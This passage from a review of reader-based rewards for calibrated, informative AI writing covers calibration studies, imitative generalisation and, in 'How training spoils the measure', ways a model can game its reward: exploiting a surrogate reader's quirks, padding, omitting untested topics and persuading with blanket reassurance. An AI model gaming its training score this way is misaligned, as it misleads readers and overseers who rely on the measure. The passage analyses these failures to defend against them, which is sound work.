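The training questions all came from TriviaQA, but the improvement carried over to other subjects and to a different writing task. Most of the drop in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate summaries. On TriviaQA with Claude as the reader, ECE was 0.388 for a model that imitated ordinary answers and 0.166 for one that imitated summaries. Training with the reader's reward then lowered ECE to 0.108, which accounts for about a fifth of the total drop, and raised accuracy by nearly four points.

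With human readers, the reward lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.116, about four fifths of the drop measured with Claude. The 95% intervals for ECE overlap only slightly. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but its intervals overlap widely, so the human results are stronger evidence of better calibration than of higher accuracy.

Beating the factuality model on ECE is easy. If the factuality model's readers gave every answer 63%, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, their ECE would be near zero on TriviaQA, 0.07 on SciQ and 0.25 on BioASQ, all lower than the ECE of the model trained on reader forecasts. In the plots for the model trained on reader forecasts, accuracy rises with confidence, so its percentages carry information that a constant 63% would not. A Brier score would have measured how much, but Band and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE.

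GPT-4 was much more accurate than the Llama models. When asked to state probabilities, it reached 77.7% accuracy on TriviaQA with an ECE of 0.212. Given eight examples of summarised samples, it reached 80.4% with an ECE of 0.119, close to the trained Llama model's 0.108. Most users would have done better to prompt a stronger model in this way, though that doesn't help a developer who wants to train the stronger model further.

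Band and colleagues name three limits. Most of the confidence statements were percentages, so the study provides little evidence about whether people and models interpret vaguer phrases the same way. Trivia questions are a rough substitute for the questions behind real decisions. The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to improve a model they can only query.

### Rewarding confidence in each sentence

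A later method rewards stated confidence without using a reader. In the system that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, describe, the model ends each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model then compares the sentence with evidence such as a Wikipedia page. If c is the stated confidence and f the measured factuality, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward depends on

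f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

A false sentence scores −2.30 if its confidence is 0.9, but only −0.22 if its confidence is 0.2. The model can therefore avoid a large penalty by saying that a sentence is doubtful.

Zhang and colleagues tried two training methods. GRPO samples several answers to a query and reinforces those with above-average rewards. DPO shows the model two copies of the same text, one with the fact-checker's scores and one with random wrong scores, and trains it to prefer the first.

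Both methods improved on simple imitation. With GRPO, the Brier score of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence fell from 0.089 to 0.060 on the kind of topics used in training, from 0.166 to 0.101 on biographies, and from 0.194 to 0.101 on PopQA. LUQ, which estimates confidence by comparing several samples, scored between 0.145 and 0.200 and took about 20 times as long.

The untrained model again shows that a low calibration error isn't enough on its own. On the topics used in training, its error was 0.060, far lower than LUQ's 0.215, but the rank correlation between its confidence and the facts was only 0.09, compared with 0.57 for LUQ.

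This method shows where a text is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't test whether readers learn anything they need from it. One of Band and colleagues' generated biographies ends with the claim that the engineer Rory Byrne "has had a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. A writer could give many such sentences full confidence and be right every time. A reader with questions about Byrne's career would learn almost nothing from them, so a reader-based reward would give them little credit. Zhang and colleagues add a separate reward for informativeness, and they report that training preserved the length and factual accuracy of their models' answers.

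They excluded Band and colleagues' model from their experiments because its confidence statements are part of the prose and hard to score automatically, so the experiments do not directly compare the two kinds of reward. Of the other methods they review, LoGU trains models to flag uncertain claims in long texts, while RewardingDoubt and SaySelf train models to state their confidence in short answers.

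### Filtering articles by predicted learning

Soós and colleagues used their KnowledgeGain score to choose training data. They collected 2,747 scientific abstracts and had a teacher model write several news articles about each. They then used their simulated panel of students to estimate how much readers would learn from each article, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate those with a positive estimated gain.

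In a blinded comparison, people preferred the trained model's articles to those of the same small model without the training 87% of the time, with a 95% interval of 79% to 92%. The baseline was prompted to draft an article and then revise it as a senior editor. The judges could see the abstract, and 62% of the reasons they gave concerned accuracy.

The evidence that readers learned more is much weaker, because normalised gain rose significantly (0.058) but raw gain did not (0.011). In a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants, topics and questions, readers of the trained model's articles did better after reading (p = 0.013), but their improvement since the first quiz was not significantly greater (p = 0.183).

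The study also can't show that filtering caused the preference. Of the two models compared, only the trained one had learned from a teacher's articles, so imitating the teacher could explain the whole result. Isolating the filter's effect would require comparing a model trained on filtered articles with one trained on unfiltered articles.

Soós and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated readers, on 300 new abstracts. The average gain was 14.9 percentage points after training on all the selected articles and 16.8 points after training on those with positive estimated gains. But they had used the same simulator to select the training articles, so the improvement could be specific to that simulator.

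Some of the trained model's articles did explain more. One question asked why cratons, the old and stable parts of continents, rose above sea level. The rival article mentioned the thickening crust but was vague about the buoyant mantle layer beneath it, which the trained model's article described. This is an improvement for readers who want to know the mechanism. However, the same question generator wrote the questions for filtering and for the human study, so the model may have learned to include the kinds of facts this generator asks about.

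### Imitative generalisation

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes using a similar score to find knowledge that people could apply to new questions. Suppose a developer has a huge number of past questions with known answers and wants to forecast the future. A neural network trained on those questions and answers may rely on patterns that no sensible person would expect to last. Christiano suggests searching instead for a text that helps people predict the past answers and that they also find plausible. People then use the text to make the forecasts.

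The best text is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + sum over known questions of log f(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is the probability people give the text before seeing the data. The second term is the reader's total log score on the known questions, where f is a model's estimate of the probability that a person who accepts the text would give the correct answer y to question x.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains why plausibility matters using a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. One text describes huskies as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. Another says that any photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both fit the labelled photos, but the second fails on a husky standing on grass.

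Suppose there are 50 husky photos, and readers of either text give the correct label for each photo a probability of 90%. Both texts then have a log score of −7.6 bits. If people think the description has a one in 100 chance of being true and the rule about white pixels has a one in a million chance, the plausibility terms are −6.6 and −19.9 bits. The totals are −14.2 and −27.5 bits, so the description scores higher.

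The plausibility term also discourages texts that just list the answers. Suppose readers without a text would give each label 50%. A line stating that photo 17 shows a husky raises the log score by one bit, but it also halves the text's plausibility, which lowers the total by one bit. If readers judge the labels independently, a complete list scores the same as no text. A general rule lowers the plausibility only once and can improve the forecasts on every photo.

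In practice, one model would learn to imitate people's plausibility judgments, and another would learn to imitate the forecasts they make after reading a text. Both would be retrained as the search found new texts. People would then use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a final model would learn from their answers and answer the rest. The model that stands in for readers learns only what people would conclude, not the correct answers, so any new knowledge has to go into the text, where people can inspect it.

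Finding a high-scoring text is hard because there are so many possible texts, and small changes in wording reveal little about which to try next. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate their proposals.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubts that written instructions could convey how proteins fold, and considers a neural network with labelled parts as an alternative. People would then judge whether the labels were plausible. For example, they would reject the labels if the part labelled as a snow detector could trigger the husky detector without any sign of ears or a tail.

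People can also be poor judges of plausibility, since many true theories sound absurd at first. Enough data can correct for this. If a true theory seems 30 bits less plausible than a false one but predicts each known answer 0.1 bits better, it scores higher overall after 300 questions. But when both texts fit the known answers equally well, as in the husky example, the choice depends entirely on people's judgment.

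Christiano also objects that someone who has read a few pages of advice won't forecast as well as someone who has practised on the data for years. A much longer text could hold more, and other models could help people find the relevant parts, for example by debating each other and quoting from it. In later replies to readers, Christiano became less hopeful about very long texts and thought they might have to look much like a network's weights to compete with ordinary training. He also accepted that the method controls only average quality, so the final model could still give disastrous answers too rarely for testing to catch them.

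Neither post reports an experiment. Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* says many details still needed working out.

### How training spoils the measure

The manipulation tests of text metrics used fixed edits, but a model in training can discover new ones. The table lists four ways the score can rise without the text improving.

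| Problem | Defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for one reader's quirks | Change readers and check with people | Band and colleagues' improvement carried over to Claude and to people |
| Packing in likely answers | Make probabilities add up to 1; charge for length | The penalty on the total worked in training; nobody here tested a charge for length |
| Dropping what the test never asks | Take questions from new sources | Soós and colleagues' raters saw no loss of quality; nobody here tested new sources |
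| Persuading instead of informing | Compare stated confidence with the truth; use readers who don't know the answer | Two studies made the comparison; neither tested for persuasion |

Errors in the surrogate reader can make a small improvement look large. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts whose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. If both are normally distributed, the draft with the highest surrogate score will appear to be about 0.39 bits better than average. On average, only 0.08 bits of that advantage will be real, and the rest will be the surrogate's error.

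A second reader with independent errors would, on average, measure the chosen draft's true advantage, 0.08 bits. But if its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first reader's, as they might for two models from the same family, it would measure 0.24 bits. Averaging the scores of four independent readers before choosing the draft would raise the true advantage to about 0.12 bits. Human readers are the most valuable check because they are the least likely to make the same mistakes as a model.

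In Band and colleagues' experiment, Claude was a weak check on the surrogate because the surrogate had learned from Claude's forecasts. The human results are more convincing, though the researchers had dropped the crowdworkers who agreed least with Claude. The KL penalty may also have helped, but the researchers report results only for the weight they chose, so its contribution is unknown.

A writer can try to raise the score by filling a briefing with every street name, date and sum of money that a question might mention. Requiring probabilities to add up to 1 stops the writer from claiming high confidence in several rival answers, but it doesn't prevent this padding. A model reader with the text in view loses nothing from the extra length, but a resident with two minutes to read may miss the main point. Testing people from memory, subtracting points for reading time, or using a broad query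 that doesn't reveal the question discourages padding.

If the training questions leave out a topic, the model can learn to leave it out too. Suppose the water main briefing has room for one more sentence, which could tell residents to run their taps before drinking the water or give the length of the new pipe. If the questions often cover measurements and never cover safety, training will favour the pipe's length. Generating more questions with the same prompt would leave the same gap, so the tester should compare the gains on the usual questions with the gains on questions from residents or an engineer.

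Ratings can provide a partial check. Soós and colleagues gave people the abstract and had them rate articles for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The trained model's average rating was slightly higher than the competing model's. But raters could notice an omission only if the missing point was in the abstract, which may itself leave out important cautions.

**Persuasion.** A proper score can reward blanket reassurance, even though it penalises text that makes readers confident of something false. Suppose 80% of the towns in the training data finish their water mains on time, and readers initially give each town a 50% chance. A writer who raises that estimate to 80% by telling every town that its project is in good hands gains an average of 0.28 bits without saying anything specific about any project. Reporting the two groups separately exposes this, because readers gain 0.68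 bits in towns that finish on time and lose 1.32 in the others. Giving readers another town's briefing would also expose it, since the score would barely change.

Writers also have an incentive to exaggerate if readers discount what they are told. Band et al. and Zhang et al. both compared stated confidence with the truth, which would reveal consistent exaggeration. But the crowdworkers in Band et al. already knew the correct answer, so the study couldn't show whether a fluent but mistaken paragraph would persuade ordinary readers. Testing this requires readers who don't know the answer and questions that the writer gets wrong.

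### Deciding when to stop

The defences work best if the developer keeps some readers and questions out of training. Suppose a council trains a model to write briefings and saves a copy every 500 steps. The council scores each copy twice, once with the surrogate reader on training questions and once with a different model as the reader on questions that residents wrote.

| Training step | Surrogate, training questions | Different reader, residents' questions |
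|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The surrogate's score keeps rising, but the second score peaks at step 1,000. After that, the model is probably learning to write for the surrogate or to answer its particular questions. The council should use the copy from step 1,000 if the later drop in the second score is larger than the margin of error.

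Choosing a copy this way makes its second score slightly too high, because the choice depends partly on luck. If the council repeats this over dozens of training runs, it will gradually select for the second reader's quirks as well. It should therefore save a group of residents and a fresh set of questions for a single test of the final model. If the model fails and the council goes back to training, the next version needs a new group and new questions.
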